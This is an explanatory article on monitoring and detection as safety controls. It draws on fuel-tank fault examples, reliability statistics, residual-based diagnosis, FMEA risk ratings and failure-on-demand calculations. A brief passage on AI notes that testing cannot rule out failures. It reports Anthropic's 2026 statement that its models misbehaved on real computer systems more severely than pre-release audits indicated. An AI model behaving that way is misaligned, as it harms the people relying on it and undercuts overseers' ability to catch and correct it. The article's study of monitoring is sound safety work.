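# Monitoring and detection as safety controls when failures cannot be ruled out

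## Why some failures cannot be ruled out, and what a control can still do

Monitoring and detection reveal when something in a system has gone wrong, so that a person or a device can step in before injury, damage or loss follows. Examples include smoke alarms, bank reconciliations, level switches in chemical plants and programs that review what an AI system does. Engineers and auditors call any measure that lowers a risk a control. Controls that detect failures would be unnecessary if designers could show, before a system is used, that it will never fail. They can sometimes show this for a very simple system but generally not for a complicated one, largely for arithmetical reasons.

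### From root cause to harm

For example, a fuel depot might have a pump that fills a storage tank, a float that drives a gauge, and a controller that stops the pump when the gauge shows 95 percent. The depot's maintenance plan leaves out cleaning the float. That omission is the root cause, the earliest condition in the chain whose removal would have prevented everything after it. Over some months, residue builds up and the float jams at 80 percent. The jammed float is a fault, a defect or abnormal condition that may lead to a failure. At the next delivery, the gauge stays at 80 percent as the fuel rises, so the pump keeps running and the tank overflows. The overflow is the failure, the event in which the tank stops doing what it is required to do. Harm may follow if the fuel soaks into the ground or the vapor ignites.

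Computer scientists add a step between fault and failure. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call this step an "error", meaning a wrong state inside the system that may later show on the outside. While the true level happens to be 80 percent, the jammed gauge reads correctly and the fault is "dormant". It becomes "active" once the reading is wrong. They note that many errors never reach the outside. There is often time to intervene after the system has gone wrong but before anything has spilled.

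Controls can act at different places along the chain. Prevention makes a fault or failure less likely, for example by adding the float to the cleaning list or buying a gauge without moving parts. Detection reveals a fault, a failure or its cause after it has arisen. An inspector may notice the gap in the maintenance plan, a monthly check may reveal the jammed float, a separate switch near the rim may sound an alarm when the fuel reaches it, and a gas sensor on the ground may register the spill. The monitor is the person, device or program that does the detecting. Containment limits how far a failure spreads or how much harm it does, as when a wall around the tank holds the spilled fuel. An alarm can prevent a spill only if someone responds to it or a valve closes while there is still room in the tank.

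Auditors divide financial controls in a similar way. The New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller's *Strengthening New Jersey Agencies* (2026) distinguishes preventive controls, which reduce the likelihood of errors and fraud, from detective controls, which identify them afterwards, and corrective controls, which repair the problem and address its root cause. In its example, an agency buys goods from a vendor. A supervisor approves the purchase beforehand (preventive), accounting staff compare the order, invoice and receiving records before they pay (detective), and any discrepancy is then resolved (corrective). The comparison happens after the mistake but before the money leaves, much like the switch near the rim. Corrective controls have no exact equivalent in the tank example, because they include both limiting the damage and revisiting the maintenance plan. Audit standards do not treat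 the three types as interchangeable, and the US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) emphasizes prevention.

### What a run without failures shows

Suppose the depot has filled the tank 1,000 times without an overflow. We can easily derive an upper limit on how often the tank overflows from this record, but we can't conclude that an overflow is impossible.

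Let p be the probability of an overflow at each filling, the same every time, and let the fillings be independent of one another. One filling passes without an overflow with probability 1 − p, and n fillings in a row do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Now look for the value of p at which such a clean record would be a 5 percent fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

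p ≈ 3/n

After n fillings without an overflow, the upper 95 percent confidence bound on the probability of an overflow is 3/n, because any higher probability would have produced no overflows less than 5 percent of the time. This is called the rule of three. The bound is three overflows per thousand fillings for n = 1,000 and three per million for n = 1,000,000. Doubling the number of fillings only halves the bound, and no finite number brings it to zero.

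The rule is widely used in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presented it to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications, and recommended it for series of more than 30 patients. At 30 patients, the rule gives a bound of 10 percent and the exact calculation gives 9.5 percent. Drug regulators also expect companies to use the rule. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, companies use it to bound the risk of a side effect that never appeared in their trials. They can also apply it to subgroups, where the bound is looser because there are fewer patients. If 3,000 people took a drug and 100 of them were over 75, the bound is 0.1 percent for the whole group and 3 percent for the oldest patients.

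The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, though, and a poor estimate of it. A new valve with no failures in 100 trials gets a bound of 3 percent, and a buyer who treats that figure as its failure rate will prefer an old valve known to fail 1 percent of the time, even if everything else about the new design suggests it is better. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds chosen for caution can backfire when used in later predictions or decisions. It recommends stating prior knowledge about the event openly and combining it with the test record. This is sound where such knowledge exists, but for very low failure rates there is seldom enough of it.

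### One failure in a billion hours

Some industries need failure rates far below three in a million. A common requirement for critical equipment in civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion (10⁹) hours of operation. In 1993 two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, asked in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long one would have to test a flight program to establish a rate that low. Software does not wear out, and a program is either right or wrong about a given input. But the inputs that arrive from the outside world depend on chance, and some trigger a design flaw, so the same arithmetic applies as for the tank.

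Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. A tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10 copies the wait is about 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it is still 114 years. Such systems are expensive, so testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. These waits understate the testing needed, because one observed failure is very weak evidence of a rate. By the rule of three, 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is this low would take about 3 × 10¹⁰ hours of testing without any failure.

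Butler and Finelli then ruled out the obvious shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted a trend to data from an earlier experiment in which a program, after six repairs, still failed on roughly 8 inputs in 10,000. If the trend held, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Another shortcut is to have several teams write the program separately and combine the versions' outputs by voting. The tester then has to show that the versions almost never fail together, and that rate is as low and as hard to observe as the failure rate the tester originally had to measure.

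They allowed an exception for systems that rarely receive input. A system that receives one input a day needs only about 1.3 years of testing to reach the same level if a tester can run ten inputs per second. Testing is therefore more feasible for a device that acts rarely, such as an emergency shutdown, than for one that steers continuously, provided that each trial can be run and judged that quickly.

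Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different method, Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that evidence revises. Suppose an observer with no prior opinion of a program watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. On their analysis, the observer should give it a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one in two, and the chance of another 9,000 is one in ten. For the observer to give the program an even chance of running for a billion more hours without a failure, it must already have run for a billion.

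A stronger prior opinion would help, but it has to be justified. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the target is a median life of a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, so the observer essentially has to believe in the million before the test begins. They considered several possible grounds for such a belief. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, a standard formula gives a probability of 11/12 that it will succeed the next time, which is far too low. Mathematical proofs can contain mistakes, though Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to reduce this problem. A more fundamental problem is that a proof covers a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Combining all these sources justifies more confidence than any one of them does, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

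A requirement of no more than one failure in a billion hours is about as strict as a passenger would want, even though nobody can verify it. The two authors pointed out that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year life, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that even IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics and software, acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability by statistical testing. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at the argument after two decades and found its basic message still valid. Cheap computing had made enormous simulated tests feasible, so the number of trials mattered less. It now mattered more whether the simulator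 behaved like the real world and whether the program that marked the answers did so correctly. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence that people can gather about it.

### Conditions nobody tested and hazards nobody listed

The rule of three assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use. If the depot ran all 1,000 fillings in summer, they carry little information about a float that sticks in frost, and more summer fillings would not help. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about software in 1993. They wrote that a program's reliability is specific to a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure from one environment to another.

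In *Runtime Certification* (2008), John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, argued that developers of flight software are good at making a program match its written requirements, and that most failures of well-made software happen when the world violates an assumption behind those requirements. In August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, pitched about as its autopilot responded to essentially random data. The unit that measures the aircraft's motion had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, but the designers of the restart procedure had assumed there would be at most one.

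The other gap is in the list of hazards. Test plans and requirements cover only the hazards that somebody thought of. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe although there was plenty of fuel on board. Two computers controlled the pumping of fuel between the tanks, with the healthier one in charge. Both had known faults that the rules for flight permitted. The one in charge had lost the ability to send commands to the pumps, and the backup stayed idle because it would take over only if both computers failed. Each part did roughly what its specification required. Rushby suggests a crude check on the result, for instance that the fuel pumps should run at least once an hour. Such a check would catch this failure even if nobody had foreseen its cause, whereas a preventive measure usually has to target a cause that someone has identified.

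General-purpose AI systems face all of these limits at once. They accept nearly any text as input, so there is no agreed population of cases from which to draw a fair test. They also handle so many requests that a million trials without a failure would still be compatible with 300 failures a day in a service that answers 100 million requests daily. Running more trials is comparatively easy, and the harder problem is making them representative, as Littlewood and Strigini found for simulated tests. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities by more than 100 participants from 11 countries, acknowledges that research benchmarks fail to capture the complexities of the real world. It treats "control", meaning monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed, as a separate area alongside risk assessment and development. In September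 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that its audits before release had not indicated that its models would misbehave as severely as they later did on real computer systems, under a combination of conditions it had never tested.

### What a second layer can add

None of this rules out low risk, but someone who needs a very low rate of harm should hesitate to base the whole safety claim on one component. Littlewood and Strigini cite the British nuclear regulator's guidance of the time, which never allowed an analyst to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs a lower failure rate has to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

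This approach is attractive because it requires far less testing. Suppose the depot can tolerate one overflow in a million fillings. Showing that directly would take about three million clean fillings. The depot could instead test the two safeguards separately. It would take 30,000 clean fillings to show that the gauge and controller let the level rise too far at most once in 10,000 fillings, and 300 clean trials to show that the switch near the rim misses at most one high level in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives one in a million, with a hundredth of the testing.

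But the multiplication is valid only if the switch is no more likely to fail when the gauge fails, and residue that jams the gauge's float may well foul the switch too. It also assumes that the alarm sounds early enough, that someone believes it, and that the pump stops. A preventive measure that works depends on none of this, because there is no overflow to catch.

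## How faults and their causes are detected

Engineers can look for the root cause of a failure, the fault, the failure itself or its effects. The earlier they look in that chain, the more time they have to act. Suppose that the float in the depot's tank has jammed at 80 percent and that a delivery now raises the level from there by 10 percentage points an hour. The tank will overflow in two hours. How much warning the staff get depends on what they detect:

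| What they detect | How | Warning before the spill |
|---|---|---|
| Root cause: nobody cleans the float | Review of the maintenance plan | Months |
| Fault: the float has jammed | Monthly check of the gauge | Up to several weeks |
| Fault: the gauge stays at 80 percent when it should read 82 | Comparison with the metered delivery | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| Result of the fault: the level reaches 98 percent | Switch near the rim | 12 minutes |
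| Failure: fuel runs over the rim | Liquid sensor inside the surrounding wall | None |
| Effect: vapor spreads | Gas detector | None, but perhaps enough time to prevent a fire |

Early signs are less conclusive, however. A depot may neglect a tank's float for years without any trouble, but a tank that is 98 percent full needs action whatever the cause.

### Limits and duplicate sensors

The simplest method is to compare a measurement with a fixed limit, as the depot's controller does when it stops the pump at 95 percent. The limit can also vary with operating conditions. *Model Based Diagnosis of Technical Processes* (Nyberg and Frisk, 2020), a course text from Linköping University, gives the example of an aircraft with a table of limits for different altitudes and speeds. Engineers can also limit how fast a value may change. In *Model-based fault-detection and diagnosis*, the control engineer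 Isermann (2005) praised limits for their simplicity and reliability, but noted that they respond only after a fairly large change and seldom reveal which fault caused it. Limits also depend on the sensor, since a gauge jammed at 80 percent will never reach 95.

A second gauge would expose the jammed one as soon as the two readings diverged, although the readings alone would not show which gauge was wrong. With three gauges, the one that disagrees with the other two is probably faulty. Nyberg and Frisk describe this method as highly reliable and say that triple sensors are common in safety-critical components. Its disadvantages are cost, space, weight and complexity. Comparing gauges also detects only differences between their readings. Three working gauges will agree while the tank leaks, and three gauges fouled by the same residue may agree on the wrong level.

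### A slow leak that no limit catches

A calculation can replace the extra sensor. In model-based detection, a computer predicts a measurement and subtracts the prediction from the actual reading. Engineers call the difference a residual. It would be zero in a fault-free system with a perfect model and perfect sensors.

Suppose the depot's tank is 10 meters high with a floor area of 100 square meters, so that each cubic meter of fuel changes the level by 1 centimeter. Alarms sound above 9.5 meters and below 2 meters. Meters record the fuel flowing in and out, and once an hour the computer updates its prediction:

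predicted level = previous predicted level + (inflow − outflow) / 100

residual = measured level − predicted level

The levels are in meters, and the flows are the cubic meters that passed during the hour. Now a leak of half a cubic meter an hour begins, on a day when the depot receives and sells 200 cubic meters:

| Hours since the leak began | Predicted level | Measured level | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
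| 0 | 6.00 m | 6.00 m | 0 cm |
| 4 | 7.00 m | 6.98 m | −2 cm |
| 10 | 5.80 m | 5.75 m | −5 cm |
| 24 | 6.00 m | 5.88 m | −12 cm |

The measured level looks normal all day, because ordinary deliveries and sales move it much more than the leak does. If the gauge readings normally scatter by a centimeter or two, the depot might set the alarm threshold for the residual at 5 centimeters. The alarm then sounds after 10 hours, when 5 cubic meters have escaped. If deliveries and sales continue to balance, the level takes 800 hours, or about 33 days, to fall to the 2-meter limit, and by then 400 cubic meters have escaped. If the staff order fuel whenever the gauge looks low, the level may never reach the limit.

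This sensitivity depends on good data. If the outflow meter reads half a percent low, the prediction drifts by 1 centimeter a day and the alarm sounds on the fifth day even though nothing has leaked. Fuel also shrinks by roughly 0.1 percent for each degree Celsius of cooling, so a drop of 10 degrees lowers a 6-meter level by about 6 centimeters. The depot could stop the drift by restarting the prediction from the measured level every morning, but then a leak of less than 5 cubic meters a day would never trigger the alarm.

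Real depots use similar bookkeeping, called inventory reconciliation. According to *Real-time Fuel Leakage Detection via Online Change Point Detection* (2024), continuous versions can distinguish a leaking pipe from a leaking underground tank and correct for temperature. They require calibrated meters and tanks and temperature-compensated data. Car makers use residuals too. Nyberg and Frisk describe engines in which a computer calculates the air flow from intake pressure and engine speed, then compares it with the measured flow. They add that diagnosis can take up more than half of an engine's control software.

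An accurate model is harder to build for a city's water pipes, whose characteristics change as they age and clog. Melnikov, Dorofieiev and colleagues (2025), in *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies*, therefore do without a hydraulic model. They use past data to work out how pressures and flows across the network normally vary together, then combine all the current readings into one number that measures the departure from that pattern. This can reveal an unusual combination of readings even if each reading is normal by itself. But the past data may contain unnoticed small leaks, which distort the estimate of normal operation. Sensors are also typically installed at only 3 to 7 percent of the network's junctions. In a 2020 competition on a benchmark network, the best of 18 teams achieved only half of the theoretically possible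 score.

### Telling a leak from a faulty gauge

With only one gauge, a growing negative residual may mean that fuel is leaking or that the gauge has begun to read low. Engineers use the term "isolation" for the task of locating the fault. Nyberg and Frisk analyze a similar case, a gas tank with one pressure sensor. A faulty sensor could produce the same readings as any leak, so the readings can never prove that there is a leak. Some readings can prove that the sensor is faulty, such as a pressure higher than it should be, because a leak cannot cause them.

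Suppose the depot adds a pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank, where the pressure rises with the height of the fuel. This provides a second measurement of the level, and the computer can now track three residuals:

| Fault | Gauge minus prediction | Pressure sensor minus prediction | Gauge minus pressure sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | Not zero | Not zero | Zero |
| Faulty gauge | Not zero | Zero | Not zero |
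| Faulty pressure sensor | Zero | Not zero | Not zero |
| Faulty flow meter | Not zero | Not zero | Zero |

The pattern separates a leak from a faulty gauge but not from a faulty flow meter. The staff can tell the latter two apart by closing all the valves overnight. A leak will keep lowering the level, while a meter that misreads by a fixed percentage will correctly read zero. Designers can find such ambiguities before building anything, because they only need to know which faults affect which equations. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) illustrates this kind of analysis with a three-tank system.

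Torres (2014), in *Robust Fault Diagnosis for Pipelines*, tested the method on a 200-meter pilot pipeline with a flow meter and a pressure sensor at each end. The simplest residual was the inflow minus the outflow. Two others compared the pressure drop along the pipe with the drop expected from the upstream flow and from the downstream flow, respectively. A leak disturbs all three residuals, but a faulty flow meter disturbs only the two that use its reading. Faults at the pump and in the downstream pressure produced identical patterns, so Torres added two more residuals to tell them apart. Torres opened a valve to imitate a leak and altered recorded measurements to imitate faulty sensors, and the residuals matched the expected patterns. The simple version of the method assumes that only one fault is present at a time.

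Residuals can also fail to respond to a fault, so a changed residual is stronger evidence of a fault than an unchanged one is of health. In *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals*, Jung (2019) simulated two connected water tanks and trained neural networks to predict the readings, using only data from fault-free operation. When Jung simulated a leak in the first tank, two of the seven residuals changed clearly. The only parts both covered were that tank's water balance and the sensor on its outflow, which would give a technician a good place to start. A third residual should have changed too but did not, perhaps because its model was too inaccurate. A technician who took every unchanged residual as proof that the parts it covered were healthy would have ruled out both the tank and the sensor, leaving no explanation.

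A faulty sensor can also disturb the process itself. *OperAItor* (2026) reports tests on a chemical process in which a reactor's pressure sensor began to give false readings. The monitor confirmed a fault within one minute because the pressure reading no longer fitted the other measurements. About half an hour after the fault began, a second, larger signal developed as the control system acted on the false reading. Across 20 other scenarios, a simple diagnostic program ranked a true fault first in 14 and among its top three guesses in all 20. This accuracy is good enough to guide an engineer, but it would be risky to base an automatic repair on the program's diagnosis alone.

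### Hidden failures, tests and inspections

All these methods need a signal from equipment that is in use. If the depot's pump breaks down, the delivery stops and the staff notice, which makes it a revealed failure. If the switch near the rim breaks, nothing changes, because the switch does nothing until the fuel reaches it. The failure stays hidden until somebody tests the switch or the tank overfills. Safety equipment such as relief valves, fire pumps and backup generators is especially prone to hidden failures because it is idle most of the time. In general, the longer such a device has gone without a test, the more likely it is to be broken when needed.

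A test reveals only failures in the parts it exercises. A button that sounds the alarm horn checks the horn, but not the switch, the wiring or the valve that should close. Lifting the switch's float by hand and watching the valve close tests much more of the system, though it doesn't show whether rising fuel would lift a float that residue has made sticky. Testing also creates a risk, because a technician may disconnect the switch for the test and forget to reconnect it.

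Equipment can carry out some tests automatically. *Basic Design for Safety Principles* (Leveson, 2006), lecture notes by a safety engineer at MIT, describes a detector with three parts: a sensor, a device that periodically simulates the hazard to see whether the sensor responds, and a monitor that raises an alarm if the responses stop. The simulated hazard must not mask a real one. Leveson warns that each addition makes the equipment more complex and so less likely to work when needed. Computers can use a simpler device, the watchdog timer, which a program must keep restarting. If the program freezes, the timer runs out and triggers a protective action. The timer does not detect a program that runs on time but calculates the wrong answer.

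Designers can also turn some hidden failures into revealed ones. Leveson's examples include railway signals that move to "stop" if their cable breaks. The depot could similarly send a current through the switch whenever the level is normal, and stop the pump whenever the current stops. A broken wire would then halt the delivery at once, which is inconvenient but safe. The switch would still need testing, because a float stuck in its lower position would go unnoticed.

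Inspectors can sometimes find a fault while a machine still performs normally by checking its condition, for example the vibration of a bearing, its temperature or the metal particles in its oil. This works for faults that develop gradually and leave traces, if the inspectors return before the wear causes a failure. It gives little protection against an electronic part that fails without warning. Inspection may also find a fault but miss its root cause. If a bearing has worn out because someone installed it out of line, its replacement will soon wear out too.

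### Checking the designers' assumptions

Violated assumptions can cause failures even when every part works correctly, so Rushby proposes that developers write down the assumptions behind their safety argument and have a program check them while the system runs. The depot might have chosen its shut-off valve on the assumption that no delivery exceeds a certain flow rate. A monitor could flag a faster delivery as soon as it began, before the level became dangerous. But a false assumption does not always cause a failure, since the system may not depend on it at that moment. Rushby therefore considers a range of responses, from recording the event to starting a repair.

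At a Renault plant, an AI model helps an operator judge photographs of welds on rear axles. *Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes a monitor for this model. Tests had shown that the model's accuracy dropped sharply when images were too dark, too bright or too blurred, so the monitor checks whether each image falls within the range of brightness and blur for which the model works well. An independent laboratory tried the monitor on 11,000 images and found that it caught 90 to 100 percent of the clearly degraded ones but also raised many false alarms. The monitor examines only the photograph, so it would miss a wrong verdict on a clear, well-lit image.

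Some assumptions are hard to monitor. On the Boeing 777 near Perth, a direct check would have required a reliable way to tell which accelerometers were faulty. Other assumptions are never listed because nobody realizes they are making them. For such cases, Rushby suggests recording how a program behaves during its tests and raising an alarm when it later behaves differently. The alarm may only mean that the testers missed a harmless situation. If that is the more likely explanation, Rushby recommends logging the event for later study instead of intervening.

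### What happens after an alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to shut the system down. Leveson points out that this requires a safe state and enough time to reach it before the damage occurs. The depot has a safe state, with the pump off and the valves closed. Other machines need more care, because cutting the power abruptly can cause damage. Leveson also advises making it quick and easy to resume work after a shutdown, so that people are less tempted to bypass the protection.

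Instead of stopping, a system may continue with fewer functions. Traffic lights, for example, can fall back to blinking red or yellow. Another option is to reconfigure the controller to work without the faulty part. If the depot's gauge fails, the controller could finish the delivery using the pressure sensor. Reconfiguring requires isolating the fault as well as detecting it. Stopping the pump is reasonable whether the tank is leaking or the gauge is wrong, but if the staff mistake a leak for a faulty gauge and switch to the predicted level, fuel will keep escaping unnoticed. Even if the gauge is faulty, switching removes one of the measurements that exposed the fault, so the next fault will be harder to detect.

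Because an aircraft in flight cannot stop, its designers have to keep enough of it working to reach a runway. They separate components to stop failures from spreading and provide spares for the most critical ones. Nyberg and Frisk argue that a model can never replace duplicate sensors in an aircraft's innermost control loops, where the switch to a working sensor has to be immediate and accurate. Rushby suggests that in the 777 incident, the autopilot could have switched to another source of air data. Even a unit of identical design might have worked, because it would probably not have had the same two faulty accelerometers. When designers cannot prevent damage, they can sometimes control where it occurs. Leveson describes engine mountings that break before the wing does, so that a violently unbalanced engine falls away and leaves the wing intact.

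Diagnosis can be easier when there are few possible responses. Rushby cites a NASA program for diagnosing faults in jet engines. There were only four possible responses to a fault: leaving the engine alone, throttling it back, switching it off or setting off its fire extinguisher. A more precise diagnosis is useful only if it would change which response is chosen.

If there is no safe state, a false alarm can be more dangerous than the fault it is meant to catch. On May 12, 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a major upset, and the aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. A built-in check in the display system treated that rate as implausible and triggered a reset, which blanked the screens. A reset may be sensible when a display has bad data, but this one removed correct data when the pilots most needed it. Rushby therefore recommends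 using a model of the whole aircraft to choose responses, so that a remedy for one component does not endanger the flight.

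## How much credit a risk analysis gives to detection

The switch near the rim of the depot's tank makes an overflow less likely, but the managers need to know how much less, because they may decide against buying a better gauge if the switch is good enough. Engineers commonly either have a team of experts rate the switch from 1 to 10 or calculate the probability that it will fail when the fuel reaches it.

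### One row of a worksheet

The ratings come from failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA. A team lists the ways each part of a product or step of a process can fail, then works out the causes and consequences. The US armed forces formalized the method in 1949, according to *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025). Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, and many car makers now require their suppliers to use it.

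At the depot, the row for the jammed gauge might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item and function | Gauge: measures the fuel level for the controller |
| Failure mode | Reading stays at 80 percent while the level rises |
| Effect | Tank overflows, and burning vapor may kill someone |
| Cause | Residue jams the float |
| Prevention control | None (the maintenance plan leaves out the float) |
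| Detection control | Switch near the rim stops the pump |
| Severity | 10 |
| Occurrence | 6 |
| Detection | 2 |
| Proposed action | Add the float to the cleaning list |

A failure mode is the way an item stops doing its job. The stuck reading is a failure of the gauge but only a fault in the tank as a whole, so what the team enters as the failure mode depends on which item it is studying. Younus and colleagues reproduce a row for a car's window motor, in which a plastic part bends (cause), the motor connects the wrong coils (failure mode) and the window moves too weakly (effect, severity 6). A team studying only the plastic part would enter the bending as the failure mode.

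Prevention and detection controls have separate columns because they affect different ratings. Cleaning the float would make it jam less often, which would lower the occurrence rating. The switch doesn't affect how often the float jams, so it can improve only the detection rating. Neither changes the severity of an overflow, although a wall that contained the fuel might.

All three scales rise with the risk, so a high detection rating means that the failure is hard to detect. A rating of 1 means that the control will almost certainly reveal the failure, and 10 means that detection is practically impossible. *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) defines detection as the possibility of diagnosing a failure mode before its effects appear in the system, which suits the switch. In the design of car parts, the rating usually concerns tests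 that engineers run before production, so a low rating is no evidence that a warning light will come on for the driver. The industry has since added a separate analysis for faults that arise on the road. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), a standard for vehicle engineers, includes ratings for how often such faults occur and how well the vehicle monitors them.

### Multiplying the three ratings

A worksheet can have hundreds of rows, so the team needs to decide which to tackle first. The traditional method is to multiply the ratings into a risk priority number, or RPN:

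RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

The gauge's RPN is 10 × 6 × 2 = 120 out of a possible 1,000. Suppose the depot's printer sometimes leaves a line off a receipt. Hardly any customer minds (severity 2), it happens as often as the float jams (occurrence 6), and nobody checks the receipts (detection 10). The RPN is again 120. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, uses these same two sets of ratings to show that the RPN can give a threat to life the same rank as a fault that customers barely notice.

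The two scores match because a good detection rating can fully offset an extreme severity rating. Without the switch, the gauge's detection rating would be 10 and its RPN 600. Installing the switch cuts the RPN to a fifth of that, the same reduction as if the worst outcome had changed from a death to a nuisance. The fivefold cut doesn't correspond to anything measured, since it would be the same whether a rating of 2 meant that the switch misses one overflow in 20 or one in 2,000.

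The ratings are ranks, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. A failure rated 10 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 3 for detection scores 90, while one rated 5, 5 and 4 scores 100. If the team had labeled the top severity level 20 instead of 10, the order of the levels would be the same, but the first failure would score 180 and rank above the second.

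The products are also unevenly spread. The 1,000 combinations of ratings yield only 120 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. The highest score is 1,000 and the next is 900, while 24 different combinations give 120. Raising severity by one point raises the RPN by 64 if the other two ratings are both 8, but by only 1 if they are both 1.

*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) called ranking failures by RPN "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". The statistician Donald Wheeler went further in the discussion below his article *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (2011), dismissing all RPN values as nonsense. He proposed writing the severity, occurrence and detection ratings side by side as a code, so that severity decides the order and the other two only break ties. One reader objected that this ranks 811 above 799, although the second failure is almost as severe, far more frequent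 and nearly impossible to detect.

Adding the ratings has a better mathematical basis if each scale is logarithmic, meaning that every step multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor. But the gauge and the printer would still tie at 18 points each, and the sums can take only 28 values. Ciani and colleagues compared several formulas on a train's heating and ventilation system and found that each solved some problems and made others worse.

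Detection is still worth asking about. *Detecting the Failures Nobody Sees* describes an FMEA at an institute where medical students train on manikins. Failures of the video recording received the highest RPN. They were less severe than some other failures, but they went unnoticed until someone asked for a recording that did not exist, whereas a disconnected manikin was obvious at once. A ranking by severity alone would have placed the recording failures lower.

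### Severity first

Car makers' associations had doubts about the RPN well before they abandoned it. The manual of the North American association AIAG (2008) suggested that teams not use the number as their main way to assess risk. The older approach also required attention for any failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN, according to Quality Digest (2020).

In 2019 AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook. Before then, suppliers to both markets had to use two sets of rating tables (VDA QMC, *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, 2023). The handbook replaced the RPN with an "action priority" of high, medium or low. A team looks up the priority in a table that gives the most weight to severity, less to occurrence and the least to detection. AIAG (2019) also announced the separate analysis for monitoring and system response on the road.

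| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge sticks | 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 | High |
| Receipt lacks a line | 2 | 6 | 10 | 120 | Low |

Detection still affects the priority in parts of the table. For a severity of 9 or 10 and an occurrence of 2 or 3, a detection rating between 7 and 10 gives high priority, and better detection lowers it. But for a severity of 7 or 8 and an occurrence of 1, the priority is low whatever the detection rating.

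If the priority is high, the team must either improve the design or record a strong justification for leaving it alone. The depot's managers could still rely on the switch, but they would have to defend that choice in writing. Under the old system, a good detection rating might have brought the gauge's score below the customer's cut-off, and no one would have had to justify leaving the design alone.

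The new method does not necessarily mean more work. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of ratings and compared action priority with the old rule of acting on any RPN of 100 or more. Acting on high and medium priorities required about as many improvements as the old rule, and acting only on high priorities required fewer. However, teams may use the scales differently in practice. Action priority also ranks what to do next without measuring the risk, so the depot's managers still do not know how often the switch will fail.

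### Calculating the chance that a switch will not work

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that covers equipment that must act correctly to keep people safe. Its general standard, IEC 61508, uses a probability where FMEA uses a rating. This is the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the equipment will not work when it has to act (a "demand"), such as when the fuel reaches the switch.

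Suppose the switch has just passed a test. Let λ be the hourly rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until the next test, where "dangerous" means that the switch would not stop the pump. If λ is constant, the probability that the switch has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), or about λt when λt is small. A demand may come at any moment between two tests that are T hours apart, so the average is

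(1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

The probability rises steadily from zero to λT, and its average is half the final value. With 2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour and a test once a year (8,760 hours), it is

2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0088

The switch would therefore miss about one demand in 114.

Now suppose that the switch checks itself continuously. Diagnostic coverage is the share of the dangerous failure rate that such self-diagnosis detects. If the coverage is 90 percent, and the depot stops the pump whenever the diagnosis finds a failure, only a tenth of the dangerous failures remain hidden:

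(1 − 0.9) × 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.00088

The switch now misses about one demand in 1,140. The depot could achieve the same without self-diagnosis by testing the switch every five weeks.

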